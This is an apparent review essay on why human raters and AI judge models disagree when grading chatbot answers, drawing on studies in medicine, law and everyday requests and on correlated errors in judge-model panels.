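Guerdan and colleagues tested judge models on 11 rating tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. They asked the models for a single verdict on each item and, separately, for every reasonable verdict. The models differed widely in how they settled unclear cases. When rating fluency, they also accepted the positive verdict in about 10% to 53% of the cases where they had given a negative one, depending on the model.

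The researchers then picked the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices and checked how well it reproduced people's decisions in practical uses, such as filtering out toxic text. In the final version of the study, covering nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues report that this standard method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge on a toxicity task but ranked seventh by agreement with people's forced choices.

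The 31% figure is a worst case and rests partly on simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second verdict. They tried a range of rates based on the judge models' own behaviour, and the gap between the methods grew as the assumed rate rose. The study shows that standard validation can go badly wrong, but not how often it does with real raters.

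### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Psychologists have another way of dividing up disagreement. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, examined inconsistent decisions by professionals such as doctors and court judges. In one study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. The book divides this variation into three parts:

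- **Level noise:** one judge is harsher than another on average.
- **Pattern noise:** judges rank the cases differently. One may be lenient in general but severe with repeat offenders.
- **Occasion noise:** the same judge would decide the same case differently on another day.

The same division applies to ratings of AI answers. Suppose Ana rates two answers 8 and 6, and Ben rates them 4 and 6. Ana's average is 7 and Ben's is 5, which is a difference in level. Ana rates the first answer above her average and Ben rates it below his, which is a difference in pattern. If Ana gives the first answer a 7 next week, the change is occasion noise. A pairwise choice would remove the difference in level, but Ana and Ben would still choose different answers.

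*Noise* uses the term for all unwanted variation, including variation that each person would defend. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is often the largest of the three kinds of noise and that it reflects people's values, preferences and tastes. Calling it noise still makes sense in a courtroom, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge was available. That is a reason to want consistent sentences, but it doesn't show that any judge made a mistake, since two judges can think carefully about punishment and reach different views about repeat offenders.

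Uniformity matters less in preference-based benchmarks. If one programmer always prefers heavily commented code and another always prefers short code, their disagreement fits the definition of stable pattern noise in *Noise*. But each may be right about what helps them, and the model's users will include both kinds of programmer. The book also accepts variety in matters of taste, such as film reviews.

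Chew and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms. If an item has one true label for everyone, a rater's consistent departure from that label counts as error, but if each rater can have their own true label, it counts as part of the truth. The labels are identical under both assumptions, so someone has to decide which assumption suits the task.

Raters can be consistent without having a considered view. A rater who misunderstands an instruction will misapply it every time, and one who is swayed by length without noticing will keep choosing long answers. Either might change their labels if someone pointed this out. Consistency doesn't show whether raters would stand by their choices once they understood what had influenced them, so benchmark designers have to ask them directly.

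### Five tests

Researchers can go back to the raters in several ways, and each gives different information.

| Test | If the disagreement disappears | If the disagreement remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same raters label the item again | At least one label was a slip, or a rater had no firm preference | The raters' choices are stable, but could be stable mistakes |
| Raters give reasons and review them later | A rater no longer stands by the label | Raters hold different views, or one still misunderstands the item |
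| Raters may accept several options | The forced choice created the disagreement | At least one rater rejects the other's choice |
| Researchers supply missing context | Raters had imagined different situations | Raters weigh qualities differently or know different things |
| Raters discuss the item | One had missed something, or one gave in | Raters probably understand each other and still differ |

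When raters label the same items again, a changed label isn't necessarily an error. In the earlier example, raters who accept both answers and choose afresh each time would change their vote 32% of the time, so about 19% of all labels would change without any mistakes. If every rater instead had a firm preference but slipped on one label in ten, about 18% would change, so the rate of change alone barely distinguishes the two cases. Comparing how often raters contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other is more informative. In the example, those figures are 19% and 43.5%, and the gap comes from stable differences between people.

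Judge models also contradict themselves from one run to the next, as *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) gave six models the same comparisons twice under identical conditions. DiffusionGemma gave the same verdict 97% of the time on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, changing its verdict on 116 of 438 comparisons in one set. Consistency was nearly perfect in maths and science and fell most when two answers were close in quality, where either verdict was defensible.

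A model can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to the answers. In the study of programmers' preferences, Qwen3-8B always picked the same letter, so it would pass this test as long as the answers stayed in the same order.

**Reviewing reasons.** This method comes from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label and explained each in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four read all 1,933 explanations, with the writers' names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

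In one pair, the first statement was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had labelled the second statement false because the price in the text was 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On review, that annotator rejected their own explanation, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three annotators accepted it.

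Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations. Removing the labels they withdrew raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50 and reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Some of the original disagreement was therefore error, but much of it remained. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but that increase is less informative because removing unpopular labels is almost bound to raise agreement.

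Weber-Genzel and colleagues let each annotator decide whether their own label was an error. This preserves unusual views, but also misunderstandings that annotators don't recognise. In 92 cases an annotator stood by an explanation for "left open" that the others had voted down, and we can't tell from the data who was right. Reading the other explanations may also have changed some annotators' minds, not just reminded them of a slip. The researchers chose items that had divided earlier annotators, so the share of errors may differ for other items.

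**Accepting several options.** Asking raters to mark every answer they accept reveals their response sets directly. In the worked example, it would show that the raters are incompatible 8% of the time, not 43.5%. The test doesn't have to cover every item. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose judges almost as well as full response sets did. But the test takes raters more effort, and a lazy rater can tick everything. It also measures which answers are good enough rather than which is best, so it misses a rater's clear preference between two acceptable answers.

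Giving raters more context can help show whether they have different standards or are imagining different situations. Physicians who disagree about a chatbot's medical advice, for example, may have different patients in mind. If they agree once they know the patient's age and history, they probably had the same standard. The added detail must still leave the raters something to judge. If researchers add "the user wants the shortest answer", agreement will rise because the instruction tells raters which answer to choose. Context can also lead raters to disagree when they had agreed only by accident, for example if both had chosen the same answer while imagining different patients.

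**Discussing the item.** Discussion helps find slips because raters who are judging an argument can point out a premise that someone overlooked. But counting every changed label as a slip would be unreliable, because people also give in to a confident colleague or to a majority. Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept the explanations anonymous and collected the reviews separately to reduce the pressure to conform. When raters do meet, researchers can afterwards ask each one privately for a label and a reason for any change. "I missed the second table" indicates a slip, whereas "everyone else seemed sure" doesn't.

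### How ties inflate disagreement

Benchmarks usually let raters accept both answers by offering a tie option. Few specify how close two answers must be to count as tied, so raters set their own thresholds. If two raters both think answer A is slightly better, one may vote for A while the other calls it a tie. A simple agreement rate counts this as a mismatch, even though they made the same judgement.

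Casu and colleagues had six people compare 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Each person could choose either answer or call a tie. The researchers left out one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. The remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements between two of them, one had called a tie and the other had picked an answer. In the other 37%, they had picked opposite answers.

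Chance alone would explain some of the 63% of mismatches that involved a tie. The raters called a tie on 23% of pairs. If they had voted at random with that tie rate and split their other votes evenly, about 54% of their mismatches would have involved a tie. The result therefore shows that most mismatches weren't direct contradictions, but it is weaker evidence that the raters agreed underneath.

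When both people picked a side, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68, which Casu and colleagues interpret as good agreement. This figure may be too high. For alpha, they recorded each vote as the name of the winning model, out of six models. If they did the same for kappa, chance agreement would be about one in six, although each rater had only two answers to choose from. A kappa of 0.68 would then mean raw agreement of about 73%, which with two options is a kappa of only 0.47. The judge models' raw agreement with people on such pairs was similar, at 69% to 75%.

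Ties also affect the comparison between people and judge models. The judge models marked 22% to 42% of pairs as ties, and five of the six did so more often than people. Casu and colleagues gave half credit when only one side marked a tie, then corrected for chance. The best judge model scored 0.32, and people scored 0.30 to 0.41 when each was compared with the other four, so on this test the model agreed with people about as well as some of them agreed with each other.

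Dropping ties would make every judge look better, but it would also let a judge avoid difficult pairs by calling them ties. The remaining pairs would differ between judges, and their number in this study ranged from 278 to 382 of the 600 comparisons with a human vote.

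## How much disagreement is noise in medicine, law and everyday requests

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, includes 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's response meets one criterion. The criteria cover topics such as emergency referrals and asking for missing information. The judgements cover 29,511 pairs of response and criterion, almost all judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

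### What the HealthBench variance figures mean

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, divided the variation in these yes-or-no labels into three parts.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (some say yes more often than others) | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are easier to meet than others) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual (everything else) | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

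The physicians were about equally strict, so level noise was small. Seven of them had unusual grading patterns, but leaving out their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Removing harsh or lenient graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement on this benchmark.

The 81.8% residual includes differences between cases on which the physicians agree, as well as disagreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as pattern noise plus occasion noise. Suppose one response tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and two physicians both mark the first response yes and the second no. The physicians agree completely, but the labels for the two responses differ, and the statistical model can only count that difference as part of the residual.

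The disagreement rate gives a better estimate than the 82% figure. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. When labels are scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, the variance within a case is half that rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is about 0.18, so disagreement makes up roughly 61% of it. About 0.04 of the residual variance comes from differences between cases that the physicians saw the same way.

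The same totals give a kappa of about 0.38. Since 77% of all labels were yes, two physicians answering yes at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases, but they actually disagreed on 22%. Borgohain and Mariathas don't report this kappa or the 61%; both follow from their published figures.

No physician graded the same case twice, so the share of disagreement that comes from slips is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency within each physician could make up 20–40% of the residual. They base this on earlier research in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. When a biopsy showed atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The estimate is little more than a guess, because atypia is notoriously hard to diagnose and reading a chatbot's response is a different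 task.

### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

A separate set of labels records physicians' consensus on whether each of 711 prompts involved uncertainty, and of what kind. The table shows how often graders disagreed about the responses for each label.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

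Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Real medical uncertainty didn't raise them (odds ratio 1.01, margin of error 0.82 to 1.25).

This is surprising, because one might expect doctors to disagree most where medicine has no clear answer. A likely reason is that graders don't have to settle the medical question. Two physicians can agree that a good response says the evidence for two treatments is evenly balanced, but they may disagree when the prompt leaves out the patient's age, because each may imagine a different patient.

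Borgohain and Mariathas note that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical effect could be fairly large. Across the three groups, 19.2% of cases were disputed. If cases with missing or ambiguous information were disputed as often as those with no uncertainty, the overall rate would fall to 13.3%, which is about 30% fewer disputes.

That calculation assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement, which nobody has tested. The researchers compared different prompts rather than adding the missing facts and asking physicians to grade again. They also don't report adjusting for the criterion. Disagreement rates in HealthBench ranged from 19.2% for cases about hedging to 30.0% for cases about seeking context. Prompts with missing information may simply have come with criteria that are harder to apply.

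Physicians also disagreed more about borderline responses than about clearly good or bad ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the researchers used the same votes to measure both quality and disagreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives a better idea of what a borderline response looks like. Two groups of physicians graded the same Chinese medical responses, making 82,500 matched decisions each. The responses they disagreed on were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or how to follow up. One physician may give credit for what a response implies while another wants it spelled out. A more precise criterion could settle such disputes.

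### Narrow and broad questions for clinicians

Physicians agree more when the question is narrower. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers to clinical questions were correct. Their average kappa was 0.612, compared with roughly 0.38 for HealthBench.

Broad ratings of quality produce less agreement. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), experienced diabetes clinicians rated advice based on patients' glucose readings. For overall quality, the intraclass correlation was 0.272 for a single clinician and 0.529 for the average of three. Averaging helps because some of the differences between clinicians cancel out. For clinical accuracy, however, even the average of three reached only 0.223. The clinicians may still have had the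 same idea of accuracy. If nearly all the advice was accurate, most of the variation in scores would come from small differences in how they scored it.

Averaging is less useful when experts hold opposing views. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated chatbot responses. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was below 0.40 on every quality they rated, and the experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. When one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. The researchers traced this to different clinical frameworks and views of what an AI system should do for someone in distress. An average of the three scores would be more stable than any one of them, but it might not represent anybody's view. Three people are too few to show how common each view is among clinicians.

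### Why law professors agreed about AI answers

One might expect more disagreement in law than in medicine, because many legal questions have no single right answer. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors who teach contract law from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten questions that others had written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which had access to the textbook, answered all 40.

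In 2,918 blind comparisons, the 16 professors chose the answer they would rather give a student. They chose AI answers over professors' answers 75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, although one chose them in only 56% of comparisons.

Salinas and colleagues also checked how often two professors made the same choice when shown the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a professor. The last column below corrects their figures for the professors' general preference for Gemini, as explained after the table.

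| Type of question | Example | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Why does contract law disfavour punitive damages? | 77% | 0.37 |
| Cases and statutes | What happened in a particular court case? | 68% | 0.12 |
| Legal doctrine | When can't someone withdraw an offer? | 65% | 0.04 |
| Hypothetical | Can I cancel a race prize while the swimmers are halfway? | 65% | 0.04 |

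Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more than their preference for AI answers required. They calculated the minimum required agreement as |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of professors who chose the AI answer in a pair. If 75% chose it, the minimum is 50%.

This test is too easy to pass. If each professor ignored the details of the pair and picked the AI answer with a 75% chance, two professors would still agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, well above 50%. The observed agreement on a pair can never be lower than this formula's result, whatever the professors' reasons.

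Gemini's win rate was 76%, so a fairer baseline is the agreement of about 63% that would occur if the choices were otherwise independent. Agreement was clearly higher than that on policy questions but only slightly higher on the other three types, which is why the kappas in the table are so low.

The professors shared some preferences despite the low kappas. They generally preferred the AI answers without knowing which ones those were, which is itself a form of agreement. Most were also more likely to choose a colleague's answer over an AI answer if the other professors had rated that colleague's answers highly. The evidence for a shared standard is therefore reasonable at the level of authors, but weak for individual pairs of answers.

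Several features of the study could explain why the professors agreed as much as they did. They all taught from the same book and had the same reader in mind, a first-year student asking a question after class. They all had instructions to consider clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching. A more varied group might also have agreed less. Of the 60 professors invited, 16 took part, and 38% of those 16 came from the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all 60.

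The answers may have made many choices easy. The researchers asked the professors to keep their answers concise, spend no more than about three minutes on each and avoid research where possible. The judges flagged about 12% of the professors' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI answers. When one answer contains a bad mistake, two experts can agree on the better one without sharing a detailed idea of what makes an answer excellent.

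Longer answers also tended to win. An increase of one standard deviation in log length multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.9. Length and other writing features explained only part of the AI advantage, but some of the agreement could come from a shared preference for fuller answers rather than from legal judgement.

The remaining disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the professors couldn't declare a tie and were instructed to choose even if it felt like tossing a coin. Some of the split votes on doctrine and hypotheticals may therefore have been arbitrary.

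Salinas and colleagues then tested whether a judge model, Llama-4 Maverick, could replace the professors. They measured how often each professor agreed with the majority of the others, and how often Maverick agreed with that same majority. Maverick agreed about as often as the most typical professor did. This is a fair baseline, but a judge that always chose the AI answer would also do well, because the majority usually chose it. The result therefore doesn't show that Maverick can recognise when a professor's answer is better.

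### Why people disagree about everyday requests

Most chatbot users aren't asking for expert work. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) challenged researchers' common practice of treating disagreement about ordinary answers as carelessness. It analyzed two datasets of people's preferences, mostly about real requests to chatbots. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the paper converted these scores into preferences.

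People disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. Weighted kappa, which gives large disagreements more weight than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. The table shows the eight most common. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

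| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

For example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the options in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. People might disagree about which answer is better without anyone making a mistake.

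Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than errors by the raters. Their categories make this plausible but don't prove it. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the raters for their reasons. They also categorised only disputed pairs. Many undisputed pairs must differ in length too, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the dispute. When three of the researchers categorised the same pairs independently, their kappa was just under 0.6.

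People don't always agree with themselves, which is another reason for caution. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons, and slight preferences were less stable than strong ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a rater whose repeated choices match only about half the time probably has no real preference. The ten people were more consistent than that, but not by a wide margin.

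If people agree with their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, people with the same taste could often disagree with each other. Suppose everyone prefers answer A but mistakenly picks B 20% of the time. One person's two choices would then differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and so would the choices of two different people. The study is too small, and its task too specific, to justify applying the 68% figure to MultiPref or HelpSteer2. But without repeated labels for those datasets, we can't tell how much of their disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste.

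*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of answers. Going back and forth between the two answers was more common among raters who disagreed, while rereading was more common among those who agreed. The researchers interpret the back-and-forth as indecision. If they are right, some opposing votes come from people who found the choice close rather than from people with firm, opposite views.

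### Do models notice when people are divided?

Zhang and colleagues also tested a judge model on pairs with different levels of human agreement. In MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on one and 73.8% of the pairs where they disagreed. Its choices therefore gave no sign that some questions were more divisive than others. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favored the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

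A judge model isn't necessarily wrong to pick a winner when people are divided. Each person in the dataset usually picked one too, and the model was asked to compare the answers, not to predict a vote. But if a benchmark treats the model's choice as what people generally prefer, an answer that half of people like can lose every time.

Three or four raters per item give only a rough idea of how divided people are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings per item for part of Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers. For 50 of these requests, they gathered 18,750 scores for 750 answers and 12,500 preferences between 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed, and the votes on some pairs were spread almost evenly from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other.

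In one example, Jiang and colleagues showed raters a request for a two-sentence advertisement for a car-cleaning service, with a limit of 30 characters per sentence. Both answers had more than two sentences, including at least one over the limit. A rater who counted might call the answers equally bad, while another might choose the catchier one. Raters can therefore disagree on a question of taste partly because some notice a mistake that others miss.

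The researchers compared people's average scores with three kinds of model score:

- **Language models:** how predictable a model finds the answer's wording
- **Reward models:** scores from models trained to predict human preferences
- **Judge models:** scores from GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading

They then repeated the comparison on the answers that divided people most. The table shows the correlations with people's average scores. The middle column covers the 30 answers with the highest entropy, which is greatest when people's scores spread evenly across the scale. The last column covers the 30 answers where the most people differed from the most common score.

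| Type of model | All 750 answers | 30 most disputed, by entropy | 30 most disputed, by share outside the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.361 | Around zero | 0.114 |
| Reward models | 0.330 | Around zero | 0.378 |
| Judge models | 0.305 | 0.070 | 0.188 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models follow human ratings less well where people disagree, however disagreement is measured, but their results are more mixed. Reward models matched human ratings slightly better than usual on the 30 answers with the most votes outside the majority. When disagreement was measured using Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), judge models' correlation with human ratings on the most disputed answers was 0.316, about the same as for all answers. Even when disagreement was measured by entropy, their correlation on the 120 most disputed answers was 0.287. A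 correlation based on only 30 answers can easily shift by 0.2 or more by chance.

There is also a statistical reason to expect a drop. If people's scores spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average must be close to 3. The most disputed answers by entropy therefore tend to have similar averages, which leaves little variation for even a perfect judge to predict. With 25 people, chance alone would typically move such an average by about 0.28 points. The correlations could be low because models judge divisive answers badly, or just because people's average scores for those answers barely differ.

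A better test would have each model predict the whole spread of ratings. If a model predicts that half of people will give an answer a 1 and half will give it a 5, reporting only the average of 3 leaves out important information about how much people disagree.

### When disagreement can be reduced

Experts can disagree with each other, so a benchmark's labels aren't necessarily reliable just because experts supplied them. The rough kappa for physicians on HealthBench is 0.38, close to the 0.389 for everyday requests in HelpSteer2. The two figures come from different tasks and different versions of kappa, so they don't show that physicians and ordinary raters are equally consistent.

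The type of question seems to matter more. The German physicians agreed fairly well when they only had to decide whether an answer was correct. Benchmarks can often get closer to that situation by splitting a broad judgement into specific ones. Even so, HealthBench's physicians had specific criteria and still disagreed in more than a fifth of cases, perhaps because a response can meet a criterion only partly or only by implication.

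Adding facts, such as a patient's age, is the most promising way to reduce disagreement without favouring anyone's opinion. In everyday disputes about length, though, telling raters to prefer short answers makes sense when the intended user wants one, but hides a difference that matters to users when their preferences vary.

Extra information would probably do even less to reduce disagreement among the mental-health experts, who differed over the proper role of a chatbot. More raters would give a more accurate estimate of how many experts hold each view, but wouldn't make the experts agree.

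The most useful next study would have physicians grade the same HealthBench cases twice, some weeks apart, with missing facts added to a random half of the unclear prompts the second time. This would test whether missing information causes disagreement, and the unchanged prompts would show how much comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. If physicians reversed about 22% of their own verdicts, that would account for all the disagreement between them, whereas almost no reversals would mean that nearly all of it comes from stable differences.

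## Why models may agree with one another and not with the expert

Suppose an expert prefers answer A and eight judge models all prefer answer B. Suppose also that one answer is better, that the expert is right on 85% of items and each judge on 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. The odds that B is better are then 0.15/0.85 × (0.8/0.2)⁸, or more than 11,000 to 1, so the expert almost certainly made a mistake. In practice, though, judge models often make the same errors, and sometimes neither answer is better.

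### When the models agree and the expert dissents

A lone dissent has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert error | The expert misread the item or missed a fact | Other experts, working without seeing any labels, choose B, and the first expert withdraws the label |
| Shared model bias | The models all reward something that experts don't value | Other experts choose A, and the models switch to A when researchers change only the suspected feature |
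| Several acceptable answers | Either answer would do, as with many requests in Infinity-Chat, and the models settle such cases alike | The expert accepts both answers when the form allows it |
| An unclear task | The expert and the models had different readers or criteria in mind | The gap closes once the instructions name the reader or rank the criteria |

A second expert would be much more useful than a ninth model for telling expert error from shared model bias. A ninth model would help little because it may have the same bias as the others.

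The direction of the disagreements also helps distinguish random expert error from a difference in standards. An expert who makes random errors should sometimes be harsher than the models and sometimes more lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judge models assessed whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty. GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the human reference in 16 cases and stricter in one, and the other three judges also tended to be more lenient. This looks like a difference in threshold rather than random error. It doesn't show whose threshold was right, and the two independent clinicians agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.47).

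### How many independent votes a panel has

If judges tend to make the same errors, a panel of them is worth fewer votes than it has members. The usual estimate is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. To measure ρ, researchers score each verdict 1 if it differs from the reference label and 0 if it matches, then correlate the judges' scores. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary by chance as much as the panel's does.

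Eight judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent votes. A hundred such judges would count as 1.98, and no panel with that correlation could exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers went against the human majority. Kohli estimates that this share would have been about 0.02% if the models had erred independently. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

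The result was similar when the judges chose between two answers. On RewardBench, a test with known correct choices, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli had to use the correct answers to identify the best one.

A panel can still be useful when its number of effective votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested judges on labels for online shopping. Its 21 judge configurations counted as about 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat every one of them. A panel is more likely to help when its members are about equally good, because a judge that is much better than the rest can be outvoted.

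### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

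Part of the gap between 60% and 33% probably comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong option can mislead both people and models. Shared errors still limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

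Agreement between models is better evidence that an answer is correct when the models that are wrong each give a different answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that the correct answer can then easily win the vote. When there are only two answers to choose from, however, any two models that are wrong must agree.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges are wrong together. If their error rates are p and q, then

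P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose two judges each choose the worse answer 20% of the time, and their errors correlate at 0.5. Both are wrong on 12% of items, both are right on 72%, and they disagree on the other 16%. When they agree, they are wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. If both disagree with the expert, who is right 85% of the time, the odds that the judges are right are only 1.06 to 1, compared with 2.8 to 1 if their errors were independent.

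Choosing judges from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, partly by reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was 8.9% for mixed pairs, barely lower than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, this share was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

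The expert's mistakes can also make judges' errors look correlated. Suppose eight judges err independently on 20% of items, and the expert's labels are wrong on 10%. When a label is wrong, every judge that got the item right is marked wrong. Each judge then differs from the label on 26% of items, and any two judges both differ from it on 10%, rather than the 6.8% expected by chance. The measured correlation is 0.17, so under the formula, eight independent judges count as only 3.7 votes.

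Kohli largely avoided this problem by using 100 people per item. A benchmark with one expert can't avoid it that way, so a high ρ against that expert's labels could mean that the models share a bias or that the expert made errors.

### A panel that hardly beat its best member

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. People compared pairs of responses that differed only in whether the advertisement came before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. For each of six qualities, including how naturally the text flowed and which version they preferred overall, they could choose either response or call a tie. The study then tested how well eight judge models predicted these choices.

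| Share of human choices predicted | Ad marked as sponsored | Ad unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight judges | 46.4% | 48.7% |
| Best single judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of all eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Small model trained on human choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Voting scored about 1.5 points higher than the average judge and about the same as the best one. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, with an average kappa of about 0.4 between pairs. Many of their differences were probably noise, because on average a judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 31% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places.

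These scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the judges' errors. The dataset has only one human judgement per comparison and quality, so nobody knows how well one person would predict another's choice. The trained model shows that better prediction was possible, but its advantage may have little to do with taste. For unmarked advertisements, it correctly identified 53% of ties, while GPT-5.4 identified 3%. GPT-5.4 did slightly better when people had picked a winner, so the trained model's whole lead came from learning when people call a tie.

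The preferred positions for the advertisement are better evidence that the models share a bias. People preferred the advertisement late in the answer when it was unmarked and after the answer when it was marked as sponsored. Seven of the eight model judges preferred it after the answer in both cases, and the eighth did so only when it was marked. Random halves of the human data gave nearly the same preferences (reliability of about 0.97), so noise in the human data can't explain the difference. DSArena's judges also differed from people in the same direction, giving more weight to tool calls and less to charts.

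### Noisy people or a different standard?

Low agreement between models and people can also come from people being inconsistent. There is a rough way to check. If models and people applied the same standard and each rater added only independent noise, the correlation between a judge and a person would be

√(correlation between two judges × correlation between two people)

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed for this calculation. Five judge models and three people per item rated answers in eight Indian languages. Task quality meant whether an answer met checkable requirements, and hallucinations meant invented facts.

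| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person, if they share a standard | Judge and person, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

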